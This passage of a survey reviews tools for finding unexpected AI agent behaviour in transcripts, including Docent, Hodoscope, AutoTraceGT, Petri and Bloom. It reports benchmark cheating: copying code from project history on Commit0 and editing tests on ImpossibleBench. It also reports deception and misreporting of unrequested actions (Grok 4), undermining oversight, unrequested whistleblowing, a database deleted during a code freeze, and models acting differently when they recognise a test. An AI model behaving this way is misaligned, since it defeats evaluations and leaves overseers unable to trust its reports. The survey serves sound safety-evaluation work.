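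The best-known example involves InterCode, a benchmark in which agents solve coding tasks by running commands and reading the results. Docent showed that GPT-4o had tried to use software packages that weren't installed in the test environment. When Meng and colleagues added the packages, the model's success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%, so it failed about 30% fewer tasks.

The researchers tested their diagnosis well by removing the suspected cause and running the tasks again. The example also shows why people who read transcripts should write down problems that aren't the model's fault. Anyone who knew only the score of 68.6% would have underestimated what GPT-4o could do with the right software. A practitioner could have found this problem without Docent by searching for "command not found" or "module not found", but only if they already suspected missing software.

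In a later case, the researchers had to decide what counted as a model failure. According to a description of Transluce's work in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Using Docent, Transluce found that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and attributed the drop to time-outs, not performance. That may be fair if the question is whether the model can solve the tasks at all, but someone waiting for an answer might well consider a slower agent worse.

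Docent has also found behaviour that nobody would have thought to search for by name. In *Introducing Docent*, Meng and colleagues describe how GPT-4o began writing nonsense about "chestnut facts" after failing repeatedly at a task. A broad request for anything surprising could find this. But the language model doing the search must then classify behaviour as surprising or not, and it may miss something that a person who knows the product would find very odd. Transluce now advertises that Docent also brings up observations automatically, so users don't always need a question.

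More precise questions have a different drawback, which is that people may not agree on what the questions mean. A talk about Transluce's work, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, gives the example of sycophancy (roughly, telling users what they want to hear), which even humans find hard to agree on how to define. Two evaluators could search the same transcripts for sycophancy and get very different results, even if both used the tool correctly.

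Meng and colleagues promise results "in only minutes". That is believable for the search itself, but a person still has to read the transcripts it finds and check the explanation. In the InterCode case, someone also had to install the packages and rerun the benchmark.

### Runs too long to read

Some agents now work for days and delegate tasks to other agents, so even a single run can be too long to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source package for such runs, built on Inspect Scout. Its example comes from an evaluation in which an agent receives a research problem based on an unpublished paper and has to write its own paper. The main agent produced 580 outputs and started 79 sub-agents, and the run generated 13 million tokens in total. At 250 words a minute and roughly three quarters of a word per token, reading it all would take about 650 hours.

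Transect puts the run on a timeline with one position for each of the main agent's outputs. Some layers show facts from the log, such as when sub-agents started, a human operator sent a message, or the software shortened the agent's working text to make room. In other layers, a language model labels what the agent was doing at each point, such as debugging or writing up. The reviewer can trace any label back to the original passage.

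In this run, the agent first spent a long stretch sorting out permissions and tools, with frequent messages from the operator. It later built and ran tests, and finally concentrated on writing and reviewing the paper. Writing and self-review took about three quarters of the tokens spent on new work. Coming up with solutions took about 22,000 tokens out of 14.5 million, or 0.15%. The judge labelled only two of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis.

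The agent may have had more ideas than the labels show, because the judge could give each output only one main label and may have missed hypotheses that came up during other work. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a missing label is weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. The judge labelled every output five times and gave 474 of them (82%) the same label each time, so it was fairly consistent, though not necessarily right. It was also the same model as the agent, Claude Opus 4.7. Language models sometimes favour their own outputs when they grade them, but it isn't clear whether this affects labels for types of activity.

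Evaluators write the list of labels beforehand, with "Other" for everything else, so a new behaviour has no label of its own. The timeline is more useful for deciding where to read. For example, Pilditch and colleagues looked up references in public registries and couldn't confirm 18 of the 46 in the agent's paper, compared with four of the 69 in the human-written paper. Some of the 18 may be real publications that the registries don't list, but a person can check 18 references in an afternoon.

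It was harder to follow what the agents did together. Pilditch and colleagues found 922 times when one agent session opened a file that another had written. For 558 of them (61%), the software couldn't determine why. In one of the clearer cases, a sub-agent was told to fix five major and four minor problems from a review, and it opened the review document. An evaluator would still have to read the later edits to find out whether it fixed them.

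Analysts who use language models for this work choose the judge, the rubric, the unit of text and the statistics, and a series of reasonable choices can produce a result that another team wouldn't get. Transect therefore stores the prompts and answers behind each label so that others can check them. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) also presents a framework for making analyses of AI behaviour verifiable, but someone still has to do the checking. Pilditch and colleagues used a single run to show what a reviewer can see with Transect, so we can't tell from their case study how many hours the tool saves compared with ordinary reading.

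### Transcripts that developers may not open

Some teams have plenty of transcripts but aren't allowed to read them, as with the "eyes off" customer data at Microsoft that Nahar and colleagues describe. Developers of ordinary software have a similar problem with private data, but they can usually work from the record a program leaves when it crashes, while a language model may give a bad answer without leaving any such sign.

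In the survey by Nahar and colleagues, 24.8% of respondents had tried using a language model to read the conversations for them, and nearly all of them found it at least somewhat useful. One team uses the model to check whether anonymised conversations went well. Another team scores each conversation while it is happening and saves only the score, which goes into a daily chart. A third showed users the model's rating of a response and asked whether they agreed. The developers received the model's rating and the user's answer but never saw the text.

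These methods work better for measurement than for discovery. If the daily score drops, the team knows something has changed but can't read the conversations to find out what. A judge could describe each failure in words, but a useful description might reveal the details the rule is supposed to protect.

On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar first suggest finding real conversations that the team is allowed to read, such as those from test users or customers who agree to share them. Failing that, the team can work with experts who do have access. For example, a medical research assistant could show a clinician the evidence for each claim, and the developers could learn what went wrong from the clinician's corrections, subject to the same privacy rules. Their third option is to remove or change private details before anyone reads the transcripts, though software for this can miss some. They consider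 invented conversations a last resort because these provide limited evidence of what real users will do.

People who agree to share their conversations may use a product differently from those who don't, so even the first option can miss failures. Customers can also tell developers what happened. A manager at Microsoft told Nahar and colleagues about an early-access programme in which customers describe what they tried and what didn't work. Developers can learn about a new failure this way without reading a transcript, as long as the customer noticed it.

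## Software that groups and ranks outputs without being told what to look for

Docent and Inspect Scout are most useful to someone who already has a question. Other programs group similar outputs, or rank the outputs in one set by how much they differ from those in another, so a person can look for odd behaviour without knowing in advance what it will be. A person still has to choose the data, read what the program puts first and decide what it means.

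### Slices, and what people make of them

The idea is older than language-model agents. A model with a good average can still do badly on one slice, a subset of the data that shares a describable feature. It might recognise 90% of stop signs overall but only half of those in snow. Zeno, a 2023 evaluation tool whose designers first interviewed 18 practitioners, lets users define slices and compare a model's performance on them, but users have to think of each slice themselves.

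Slice discovery algorithms are meant to remove that step. They convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and look for clusters that contain many errors. A person then looks at the images in a cluster and says what they have in common.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people draw correct conclusions from these clusters. They ran two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on the results of a model that detects objects in photos. For comparison, they made groups of photos picked at random from the model's errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photos. For each group, the students described the kind of photo they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza.

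The researchers then collected up to 40 photos that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photos of the same object in general. They found enough photos to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Photos that fitted the description, out of 20 |
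|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, and more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its groups were still wrong.

Groups with a clear theme were no more reliable than the others. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted a description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two algorithms' groups. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the algorithms favour photos the model gets wrong. Suppose a model misses 30% of aeroplanes at any time of day, including 60 of the 200 photographed at dusk. An algorithm could return 14 of those misses and six dusk photos in which the model detected the aeroplane. A viewer would see a 70% error rate and an obvious theme, and wrongly conclude that the model does worse at dusk.

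Three students looked at each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups. The whole session took 30 to 55 minutes, or less than five minutes per group, not counting the time the researchers spent finding and labelling photos to check the descriptions. A team that skips this check could waste weeks collecting photos, of aeroplanes at dusk for example, because of a wrong description.

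Slice discovery also requires a correct answer for every item, so that the errors can be marked for the algorithm. With agent transcripts, often nobody knows yet where the errors are.

### Comparing groups of runs

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares groups of runs to find differences between them, rather than searching for errors. The groups might be runs by several models on the same benchmark, or by one model on two sets of tasks. The method relies on misbehaviour being more common in some groups than in others, which is often true when a new model has learned a trick that older ones don't use.

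Hodoscope first splits each run into actions (individual tool calls). A language model summarises each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason. If an agent displays lines 360 to 380 of a file, the model writes that the agent read a range of lines from a source file to inspect the surrounding logic. The model is instructed to leave out file and library names, so that the same behaviour in two software projects gets nearly the same summary.

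The program then turns the summaries into embeddings and places them on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. It estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. For group $g$ at point $p$, the difference from the other groups is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $\hat f_g(p)$ is the density of group $g$'s actions at that point. If three models have densities of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.02 at some point, the difference for the first model is $0.09 - 0.015 = 0.075$. The map shows such areas in red, and the reviewer can click on a point to read the original action.

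For reviewers who prefer a list, the program can rank the actions. It puts the action with the greatest density difference first. It then gives each remaining action a weight based on its density difference, multiplies the weight by the distance to the nearest action already on the list, and adds the action with the highest score. An action with a weight of 1.0 at a distance of 0.5 scores 0.5, while one with a weight of 0.4 at a distance of 2.0 scores 0.8 and comes next. Factoring in distance keeps the reviewer from reading 20 versions of the same command.

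Hodoscope's main finding concerns Commit0, a benchmark in which agents have to rewrite code that the designers removed from a software library. The designers had left the project's history available, so an agent could look up an earlier version and copy the missing code. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models, and a cluster of commands for browsing this history stood out for one, MiniMax-M2.5. The benchmark's maintainers then removed the history and ran the models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds.

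Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the published scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so there were probably 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell by five tasks and the others' by two each, and chance may explain part of the smaller drops.

Nobody had reported this flaw in Commit0, but a similar one in SWE-bench had been public since September 2025. Someone who knew about the SWE-bench flaw could have searched the Commit0 transcripts for history commands by name. Apparently nobody had thought to do so, which is why Hodoscope was useful here.

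The researchers also used Hodoscope to find two known problems. One was the history flaw in SWE-bench, this time in runs of a model called iQuest-Coder-V1. The other was cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. Two of the three researchers had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they had a good idea of what cheating on it would look like. The team reports that each of the three findings took less than ten minutes of review and no more than 12 actions.

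### How much reading the ranking saves

Zhong and colleagues measure the saving with rank-to-first-hit, the position on the list of the first action that is itself confirmed misbehaviour. If that action is fourth, a reviewer starting at the top reads four actions to find it. They ran each test ten times on random halves of the data and used a fixed rule to identify hits, such as any edit to a test file in ImpossibleBench.

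| Data | Share of actions that are hits | Average rank in random order | With Hodoscope | With Hodoscope, but no comparison between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, MiniMax-M2.5 | 17.3% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 | 1.1% | 91 | 4 | 62 |
| SWE-bench, iQuest-Coder-V1 | 3.3% | 29 | 3 | 4 |

Hodoscope reduced the number of actions a person had to read by a factor of 6 to 23. At a minute per action, this saves five minutes on Commit0, 26 minutes on SWE-bench and nearly an hour and a half on ImpossibleBench. The savings are small because the behaviours were common enough that someone reading actions in random order would probably have found any one of them within a few hours.

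The method would save much more time on a behaviour that occurs in one action in 10,000. An evaluator who reviews actions in random order, at a minute each, would take 167 hours on average to find one, and a 23-fold saving would cut that to about seven hours. But the researchers didn't test behaviours that rare, and they warn that something an agent does in a single run may not form a visible cluster.

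The comparison between groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the rank without it varied widely between repetitions. The summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where the first hit came at rank 31 on average when the program used the raw text of the actions instead, slightly worse than random order.

The fixed rule also counts every hit, including those a person might miss. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent looked through a project's history, and the model called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they described the known exploit. A reviewer who hadn't heard of the exploit could make the same mistake with the first action on the list. On SWE-bench and ImpossibleBench, the first 20 actions contained fewer than two hits on average, so a reviewer who overlooked one might have to read many more actions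 to find another.

The computing cost is low. Processing 11,855 actions from the SWE-bench runs cost about $35, and cheaper models ranked the actions about as well.

Evaluators can also add a finding to a judge's instructions, though this doesn't always help. The researchers gave four judges six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope. The two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, got better at telling cheating runs from honest ones, but GPT-5.4-mini got worse. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 58% of the cheating runs, down from 86% without the examples. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it worse at detecting kinds of cheating they didn't cover.

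### Automatic open coding

A program can also imitate the way people take notes on transcripts and then group the notes. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoTraceGT, which uses language models for both steps. The steps are known as open coding and axial coding in grounded theory, a qualitative research method.

AutoTraceGT works in rounds of 30 transcripts. One model reads each transcript and attaches short codes to passages, each with a quotation as evidence. It is instructed to code the kind of behaviour rather than the action itself. For an agent that requests the same directory three times, a good code would describe repeating steps without making progress. A second model groups the codes from that round into categories. A third compares these with the running list and adds each one, merges it with an existing category,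 splits a category or flags a problem. When the list has settled, a fourth model writes an explanation of why the runs succeed or fail.

In one set of coding runs, for example, the running list had a category called "edit application errors", which began with nine examples of edits that the software rejected or that broke the code immediately. Over nine further versions of the list, the program merged ten similar proposals into this category, such as "misapplied edits" and "syntax-breaking edits", and it grew to 84 examples.

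Lu and colleagues compared the program's categories with lists that human experts made for failed runs on three benchmarks. They used another language model to judge whether two categories described the same failure. The last column in the table shows a simpler method, in which a model reads as many transcripts as it can take in at once and writes the list in a single pass.

| Benchmark | Human categories covered | Individual runs whose human explanation was covered | Human categories covered in a single pass |
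|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 75.0% | 82.4% | 60.0% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 73.7% | 58.0% | 54.5% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 90.9% | 87.9% | 63.6% |

These percentages are probably approximate, because the paper gives 15, 11 and 10 human categories for the three benchmarks, and none of AutoTraceGT's coverage figures works out to a whole number of categories (75% of 15 is 11.25). On GAIA, the program covered nearly three quarters of the categories but explained only 58% of the failures, so someone relying on its list would have had no good explanation for about two failures in five.

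The program also produced 17 categories that didn't match anything on the human lists. Two graduate students reviewed them and considered all 17 real behaviours, and both classed 14 as related to failure. In one example from GAIA, an agent announces a change of plan and then carries on as before. The experts' scheme divided failures by stage, such as planning or execution, and had no category for one that falls between two stages. The students saw the program's notes on each category, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

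This is reasonable evidence that AutoTraceGT can find behaviours that experts missed, but it doesn't estimate how many behaviours both the experts and the program missed. Comparing the program's output with a human list measures only how much of that list the program recovers.

AutoTraceGT stops when additions make up less than 20% of the changes to its list in two consecutive rounds. On one dataset of software engineering runs, it stopped after six rounds, or 180 transcripts. A behaviour that occurs in one transcript in 500 has a 30% chance of appearing in a sample of that size. Analysing the 180 transcripts cost $1.91, so a team looking for rare behaviours could let the program continue through thousands of transcripts for perhaps $100. The stopping rule makes more sense for human readers, who get tired.

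The stopping point also depends on how readily the program merges categories. By default it merges whenever it can. When Lu and colleagues gave adding and merging equal priority and turned off early stopping, the program produced 26 categories instead of 20.

Lu and colleagues estimate that paying a person to code a transcript costs $3.33, assuming eight minutes of work at $25 an hour. For 180 transcripts, that is $600 and 24 hours of work. The comparison leaves out the time people spend checking the program's categories, which the study didn't measure. The researchers say people should treat the categories as hypotheses to review.

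### Why the summariser isn't told which runs failed

*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) used a similar process on 2,981 runs in which agents operated ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard. Of these runs, 701 passed and 2,280 failed. A language model first divided each run into phases and described what the agent did. It wasn't given a list of categories or told whether the run had passed. Another model read these descriptions in mixed batches and picked out recurring patterns, which the researchers reduced to 15. A final step checked which patterns were present in each run.

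The researchers withheld the results so that the model wouldn't just look for the failures it expected. For example, an agent might click "Save" three times because the program is slow. A model that knows the run failed might write that the agent got stuck in a loop, while one that knows it passed might write that the agent waited for the file to save, or not mention the clicks at all.

This can create a difference where none exists. Suppose agents repeat actions in 40% of passed runs and 40% of failed ones. If the model reports 90% of these cases in failed runs but only 60% in passed runs, the analysis will show repetition in 36% of failures and 24% of successes. A reader might spend days trying to fix a habit that is unrelated to failure.

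Withholding the results doesn't completely remove this problem, because the model sees the whole run, and an error message on the last screen reveals the outcome. AutoTraceGT does less to prevent the problem. The model that groups its codes receives the outcome of each run and is instructed to consider how a behaviour differs between successes and failures.

Aggarwal and colleagues found several large differences between failed and passed runs. Obstacles such as failed logins and unreachable services took up 23% of the steps in failed runs but only 4% in passed ones. Agents gave up on the program's ordinary interface and switched to a command line or another tool in 38% of failed runs and 19% of passed ones. Saving or exporting a file was more common in passed runs (52%, compared with 33% of failed ones), probably just because successful agents more often got to the end of the task.

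Even a fair description of each run doesn't show what causes failure, because agents may behave differently on hard tasks. For example, several studies had reported that longer runs fail more often. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites Mehtiyev and Assunção, who found that the relationship reversed across 9,374 runs once they accounted for task difficulty.

| | Short runs that failed | Long runs that failed |
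|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Hard tasks | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All tasks | 42 of 100 (42%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

Long runs look worse overall only because most of them were attempts at hard tasks. Similarly, switching to a command line may be a sensible response to a difficult task rather than a cause of failure. An evaluator could check this by comparing passed and failed attempts at the same task.

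### Fragments, and many answers to one prompt

When the outputs are stories or advertisements rather than agent runs, the problem may be a single phrase. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that evaluates outputs piece by piece. The user first chooses a criterion, such as whether an explanation suits a young child. A language model then picks out the relevant fragments of each output, describes what each one does and marks it as good or bad. In an explanation of the immune system, for example, it might label cells "shooting their special microscopic guns" as war imagery. The tool groups similar fragments from all the outputs on a map, so the user can see whether the same kind of imagery recurs.

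Evalet's users have to name a criterion, but not the ways an output might meet it or fall short. Evalet would probably not draw attention to a false medical claim if the only criterion was whether the text was engaging.

Ten people who had worked on projects with language models tried Evalet and a second version that gave only one score and one explanation for each whole output. With each version, they had 15 minutes to look through 100 horror stories or advertisements. They listed problems with the texts and with the automatic evaluations, such as a judgement they disagreed with or two similar phrases with different marks.

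| Average per person | Fragments | Whole outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with the evaluations | 3.40 | 2.30 |
| Problems with the texts | 2.70 | 3.60 |
| Confidence that they could fix the problems in the texts, out of 7 | 5.10 | 3.00 |

The paper's headline result, that people found 48% more problems with the evaluations, comes from the first row. The second row matters more for finding unexpected behaviour in the model being tested, and the fragments don't seem to have helped there. People using Evalet found fewer problems with the texts, though with only ten participants the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.09$). They found about six problems in total whichever version they used, so Evalet seems to have changed which problems they noticed rather than how many.

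The participants' comments suggest a reason. With whole outputs, several of them distrusted the automatic evaluations and read the texts themselves. Participants opened texts about 34 times on average with whole outputs and 21 times with fragments. Reading the texts led them to notice general faults, such as poor writing or weak logic, which they were less sure how to fix. With fragments, some said they lost sight of the bigger picture. Someone looking at a map of sentences may not notice that a story makes no sense, because each sentence can be good on its own.

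Evaluators can also compare many answers to the same prompt. Kim and colleagues cite work by Gero and others on displays that highlight exact matches and unique words across a model's outputs. Suppose a team asks a support agent the same question about refunds 200 times. In 196 answers, the agent says customers have 30 days to return an item, and in four it says 90. Anyone who reads a single answer will probably see the usual one. A display that highlights rare words would make the four stand out without a rubric, a second group of runs or any knowledge of the right answer. This works best for short answers, because almost every long answer contains some words that the others don't.

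### What these programs can miss

Each of these programs reduces what people have to read, and the unexpected behaviour may be in the part it removes. Hodoscope's summaries, for example, could miss what was wrong in a case like Replit's deleted database, because the summariser receives one action and its result, but not the much earlier instruction to change nothing. It also leaves out specific names, so deleting a customer table from a live database could get almost the same summary as deleting one from a test database. The reviewer can open the original action, but will only do so if something about the summary or its place on the map makes her curious.

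Clustering can also hide rare cases. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) describes a small system that decides whether to grant people access to something. The clustering program sorted the system's answers into five clusters, with 58, 37, 1, 1 and 1 answers. The researchers treated the three single answers as negligible. That may be sensible when the aim is to improve the system's usual behaviour, but someone looking for unexpected behaviour should read those three first, which would take only a few minutes. AutoTraceGT handles this better because it instructs the model to list codes that don't fit any category instead of forcing them into one.

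Batching in the analysis by Aggarwal and colleagues could have a similar effect. A behaviour that occurs in one run in 500 would appear in about six of the 2,981 runs. If each batch contained 50 descriptions, there would be about 60 batches and a roughly 77% chance that no two of the six runs shared a batch. In that case, a model asked for recurring patterns would probably leave out all six.

Hodoscope works best when the comparison group behaves differently. If all 15 models had copied code from the Commit0 history equally often, the density difference would have been close to zero and the cluster wouldn't have stood out. A team with only one agent could compare runs from before and after a change of model, or runs with and without a code freeze if someone has thought to check whether freezes matter.

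| Method | What it needs | What it can easily miss | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice discovery | A correct answer for every item | Errors that don't cluster | Whether 15 people's descriptions were correct |
| Hodoscope | Preferably two or more groups of runs | Behaviour that is equally common in every group, or that occurs in one run | How many actions come before the first hit |
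| AutoTraceGT | Enough transcripts for several rounds | Behaviour that doesn't appear before the program stops | How much of a human list it covers |
| The *Gym-Anything* analysis | Many runs, with results for the final comparison | Behaviour that doesn't recur within a batch | How often each pattern appears in passed and failed runs |
| Evalet | A criterion chosen by the user | Faults in an output as a whole | How many problems ten people found in 15 minutes |

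Only the Evalet study gave people outside the research team a fixed amount of time and counted the problems they found. It didn't find that the tool helped them find more problems in the model's outputs. Hodoscope's ranking is the most promising for saving time, but its rank-to-first-hit measure counts actions rather than minutes and assumes that the reviewer recognises the problem on sight. A better test would give two groups of reviewers the same set of transcripts, have one group use the tool and the other read a random sample, and measure how long each group took to describe a behaviour that nobody had told them about.

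## Agents that search for unexpected behaviour

Search agents create new situations for the target model, while software that ranks or groups outputs can work only with the transcripts a team already has. The agent is a language model that writes prompts or plays a user. The target model responds, and a judge scores the result. The agent or a person then decides what to try next.

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a coding agent like Replit's. She instructs the searching model, often called the auditor, to play a company owner who has declared a code freeze, and to make one database query come back empty. The auditor writes the agent's instructions, invents a database tool and sends the first message. When the agent runs a query, the auditor returns a made-up empty result. If the agent's reply is only a question about what to do next, the auditor can go back a few turns and add an angry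 customer. The judge scores the transcript for destructive actions, and the evaluator reads it if the score is high.

She could get a hundred versions of this conversation without writing any of them herself, but she still had to think of the freeze.

### Training a model to find prompts

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a model specially for this kind of search. Their investigator receives a description of a behaviour and writes a single prompt to bring it out. In most of their experiments the target was Llama-3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. The training has four steps:

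1. Collect ordinary prompts and record the target's response to each.
2. Reverse the pairs, and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the response.
3. Have the investigator write several prompts for each wanted response, and train it to prefer those that make the response more likely.
4. Repeat the third step, with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

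Without the penalty, the investigator may settle on one trick, such as asking the target to repeat the wanted words. The penalised score of a prompt $x$ for a wanted response $y$ is

$$r(x,y) = \ln p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) - \lambda \ln p_{\text{earlier}}(x \mid y)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. A "repeat after me" prompt that works 90% of the time, and that earlier versions would write with a probability of 0.1, scores about 1.0. A new kind of prompt that works only 30% of the time but had an earlier probability of 0.0001 scores 3.4, so the investigator learns to write more like it.

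For behaviours that don't depend on exact words, the researchers use a rubric with a question and an answer. In one example, the question is why veins look blue, and the answer is the common but wrong belief that the blood in them lacks oxygen. The investigator first works out a response that would fit the rubric, then looks for a prompt that produces it.

Li and colleagues report an 85% success rate for hallucinations and over 80% for a set of aberrant behaviours. These figures measure how often the search succeeded, not how often Llama behaves this way in ordinary use. A search counts as a success if the investigator finds a prompt that produces the behaviour, even if users would see that behaviour only once in a million conversations.

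The researchers also chose the behaviours beforehand, taking the aberrant ones from a psychology manual. The investigator agent can find prompts nobody had thought of, much as human red teamers did, but it searches for behaviours the researchers have already specified. People may still notice something unexpected when they read the responses.

### Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents an open-source tool that runs longer conversations. The evaluator writes seed instructions, short briefs for the auditor like the one about the code freeze. The auditor can set the target's instructions, send it messages, create tools and make up their results, return to an earlier point in the conversation, and write the beginning of the target's reply.

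In one of the more detailed seeds, the auditor plays a hospital administrator and leaves a memo for the target to find, to see whether the target switches off a monitoring system. Another seed tells the auditor to communicate only in up and down arrows and to try to make the target misbehave, which leaves far more room for unexpected behaviour. But Anthropic found that current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch and recommends specific instructions, so Petri works best when a person has already done much of the thinking.

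A judge scores each transcript on 36 default dimensions. Some are specific, such as self-preservation, and others are deliberately broad, such as whether a transcript needs attention. The broad ones can help evaluators find unexpected behaviour because a transcript can score highly on them without fitting any named behaviour. The judge has to quote relevant passages before it writes a summary, which substantially reduced the number of details it made up.

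A pilot of Petri tested 14 target models with 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor, which produced 555 transcripts per target, or 7,770 in total. If each had 20,000 tokens, a person would need about an hour to read one and nearly four years of 40-hour weeks to read them all. Petri brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and whistleblowing, in which the model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked.

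Anthropic had already studied whistleblowing with earlier auditing agents. When researchers read transcripts of Claude Sonnet 3.7, they identified four factors that might affect this behaviour: how independently the model was acting, whether the company's leaders were involved, whether the text contained dramatic hints, and whether anyone had done anything wrong. They then changed these factors one at a time.

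Models were less likely to contact outsiders when they had a user to report to or when the leaders seemed uninvolved. Dramatic hints had a measurable effect on only two models. Some models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents said this was harmless. The result is surprising, but people had designed the scenario to test their suspicion that models were following the logic of a story.

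The next version produced a clearer discovery. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that Grok 4, a model from xAI, scored high for deceiving users. Researchers who read the transcripts behind the score found that Grok 4 often took an action nobody had requested and then misrepresented it when questioned. The judge scored deception and unrequested actions separately, and people noticed that the two often occurred together.

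Petri also has faults that can create false findings or hide real ones. Early auditors used leading questions, pushed targets too hard or stopped after one refusal. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it acted as if it were the target in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one faulty tool call in about 30%. As a judge, GPT-5 gave other OpenAI models lower misalignment scores than the other judges did. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. Anthropic considers some variation in scores useful in exploratory work because it makes a judge less likely to give a whole group of interesting transcripts low scores.

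Petri can save a lot of time. An experiment on whether models rely on their written reasoning took more than an afternoon to build from scratch, but about 15 minutes to build in Petri. However, the researchers built the Petri version a few months later, so they already knew what the experiment should look like.

### Bloom, and a check that failed

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool to Petri for behaviours that evaluators can already describe. One model expands the description and writes scenarios, another acts them out with the target model, and a judge scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The researchers recommend Petri for exploring and Bloom for measuring how often a behaviour occurs.

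The researchers tested Bloom on ten models with hidden instructions to behave oddly, for example by becoming more cheerful as a conversation went on. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from ordinary versions of the same models. The exception was a model instructed to promote itself. The researchers discovered only when they read the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often.

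The choice of searching model can also affect the result. The gap in increasing cheerfulness between the odd model and the ordinary one was about six points when Claude Opus 4.1 did the searching, but only about one point with GPT-5. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the odd model hardly had this habit.

The judge, Opus 4.1, was more reliable. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. But the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by looking at Claude models' mistakes, so other models may do worse as judges.

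Anthropic later handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a version of Bloom that can turn a behaviour such as sycophancy into seeds and scoring dimensions for Petri. People then don't have to write each seed, but they still have to supply the behaviour.

### Models that recognise a test

A target model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and the messages from Petri's simulated users contain plenty of clues. Anthropic compared these messages with real chats and found that the simulated users used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. One scenario contained messages dated 2024, which a newer model could recognise as too old to be from a live conversation.

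For Petri 2.0, people rewrote the seeds, and a classifier checked each of the auditor's turns and requested a new version if it seemed unrealistic. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models said they were in a test, with a median relative drop of 47.3%. This figure counts only stated suspicion. Anthropic expects unspoken recognition to fall as well but has no firm evidence of how much.

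When people rewrote the scenarios to make them more natural, they moved opportunities for misbehaviour to later in the conversation and surrounded them with ordinary material. Some target models then missed these opportunities, so a low score might mean either that a model had noticed an opportunity and not taken it or that it hadn't noticed one.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism by giving a judge one audit transcript and one real transcript and asking which is the test. The realism win rate is how often the judge picks wrongly, so a rate of 50% would mean that it was guessing. This measure doesn't depend on the target's own statements. In audits that gave coding agents an impossible task and a chance to cheat, the rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool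 definitions and code.

Real materials helped much less in a scenario about an impending shutdown. The rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the seed, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the materials then raised it to 19.3%. The judge also treated real conversations that involved harmful requests as possible tests. Some situations look like tests however realistic the files are, including many that safety evaluators most want to study.

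Making the audits more realistic didn't significantly change how often the main target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on the coding tasks. But at 32.8%, a judge could still identify most of the audits, so the target may have recognised them too. Kissane and colleagues mention that models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain that an interaction is or isn't a test.

Realistic prompts alone don't make an audit realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose individual prompts were hard to distinguish from real ones, but giving it to a Petri auditor didn't make the audits more realistic. Dish, an add-on that Meridian Labs developed with the UK AI Security Institute, instead runs the target inside the same software as in actual use, with its real instructions and tools.

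### Audits before a model's release

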